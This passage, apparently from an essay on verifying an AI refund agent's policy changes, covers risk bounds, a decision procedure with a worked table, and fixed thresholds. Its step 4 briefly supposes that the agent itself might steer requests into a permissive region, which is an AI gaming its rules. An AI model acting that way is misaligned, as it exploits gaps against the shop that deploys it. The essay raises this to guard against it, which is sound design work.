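The remaining reason is a proven limit on exposure multiplied by harm. If the refund system can pay at most $2,000 a day without a supervisor's approval, wrongly permitted refunds below that limit can't lose more than $2,000 a day, whatever the distribution and however clever the attacker. A cap like this is often easier to verify than a forecast. It works for harms that add up, such as financial losses, but not when a single action can cause the full harm, such as publishing a private document.

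### Why a large region can be harmless

A large region can be acceptable for the same reasons. Its inputs may never occur, as with refunds above the price of anything the shop sells. The difference may also be the purpose of the change, as with the refund agent's 90-day limit.

A large region is also fairly safe if it lies entirely on the strict side and people can appeal. A new rule that sends a tenth of all requests to a supervisor may be expensive, but the shop will see the cost on the first day and can reverse the change. Tests and complaints usually find large differences like this, but a one-in-a-million permission to pay the wrong person may stay hidden for years and have no effect until somebody exploits it.

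### A decision procedure

These considerations suggest an order of work:

1. State which specification will run and which one describes what the owner wants.
2. Divide each one-sided difference by cause, and set aside intended changes.
3. For each remaining cause, find the worst harm that a single input can do.
4. Ask whether anybody, including the agent itself, could gain by steering requests into the region. If so, ignore the shares and assume that it will happen as often as the system allows.
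5. Otherwise, multiply the upper end of the deployment share by the number of requests and by the harm. Allow for changes in the distribution and for long sessions.
6. Fix the rule, add a safeguard or a cap, or accept the difference and record why.
7. Repeat the measurement when the rule, the agent, the users or the number of requests changes.

For the refund agent, suppose that B is about to replace A, the shop wants the 90-day limit, and it handles 1,000 requests a day:

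| Cause | Requests a day | Effect of B | Worth aiming for? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders over 90 days old | 24 | needs a supervisor | no | accept as intended |
| Exactly $500, recent order | 17 | needs a supervisor | no | change "below 500" to "at most 500" |
| Small refunds to unverified customers | 15 | pays up to $20 | yes | remove, or cap the daily total |

The last cause affects the fewest requests, and at the forecast rate it costs at most $300 a day. But if somebody automates 10,000 claims of $20, the loss can reach $200,000, and a share calculated from past requests does not limit that loss. The change for orders of exactly $500 is worth making because it is easy and saves supervisors 17 decisions a day, not because the difference is dangerous.

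Step 4 is deliberately pessimistic, and a company that applied it to every trivial gain would never finish. If a difference is worth only one dollar to an attacker, the company can use step 5 instead, with a high estimate of how many people will try to exploit it.

### Fixed thresholds

It would be simpler to set one limit in advance, such as "accept any change that affects less than 0.1% of requests". A team with a deadline would find it harder to talk itself into an exception, two reviewers would reach the same decision, and software could check thousands of changes that no person has time to read. AWS's limit of 2^24 addresses for public access is a good example because it is based on the size of block that a single company can own.

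Other industries also use fixed limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Unlike a percentage of inputs, this limit specifies both a severity and a unit of exposure. If we measure only the percentage of inputs, a wrong refund and a deleted database count the same.

Percentage limits are also easy to evade, even by accident. Ten successive edits that each change 0.9% of verdicts all pass a limit of 1%, but together they can change 9%. Comparing each new version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor prevents this. If the limit applies to the uniform share, adding inputs on which both specifications agree lowers the percentage and can also bring a change under the limit.

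Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes that a decision-making AI system may act only if the probability of a violation is below one limit and the average loss in the worst cases is below another. Duffey acknowledges that choosing the limits is a value judgement, because it trades needless refusals against rare disasters. Two limits are better than one, but Duffey estimates both quantities by simulation, and a run of 10,000 simulations has a 99% chance of missing a one-in-a-million disaster. If the run misses it and nothing else goes wrong, both estimates are zero, and Duffey's default interval, the bootstrap, doesn't reflect the missed risk.

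Fixed thresholds work best when each level of harm has its own, expressed as a number of events over time. A company might accept 100 mistaken small refunds a month but only one severe disagreement in ten years. At ten million requests a day, one in ten years is about 3 in every 100 billion requests. Confirming a rate this low by sampling would take about 110 billion draws without a disagreement, so the practical choice for severe harms is to have a solver prove that the region is empty, or to limit the damage in a way that does not depend on the rule.
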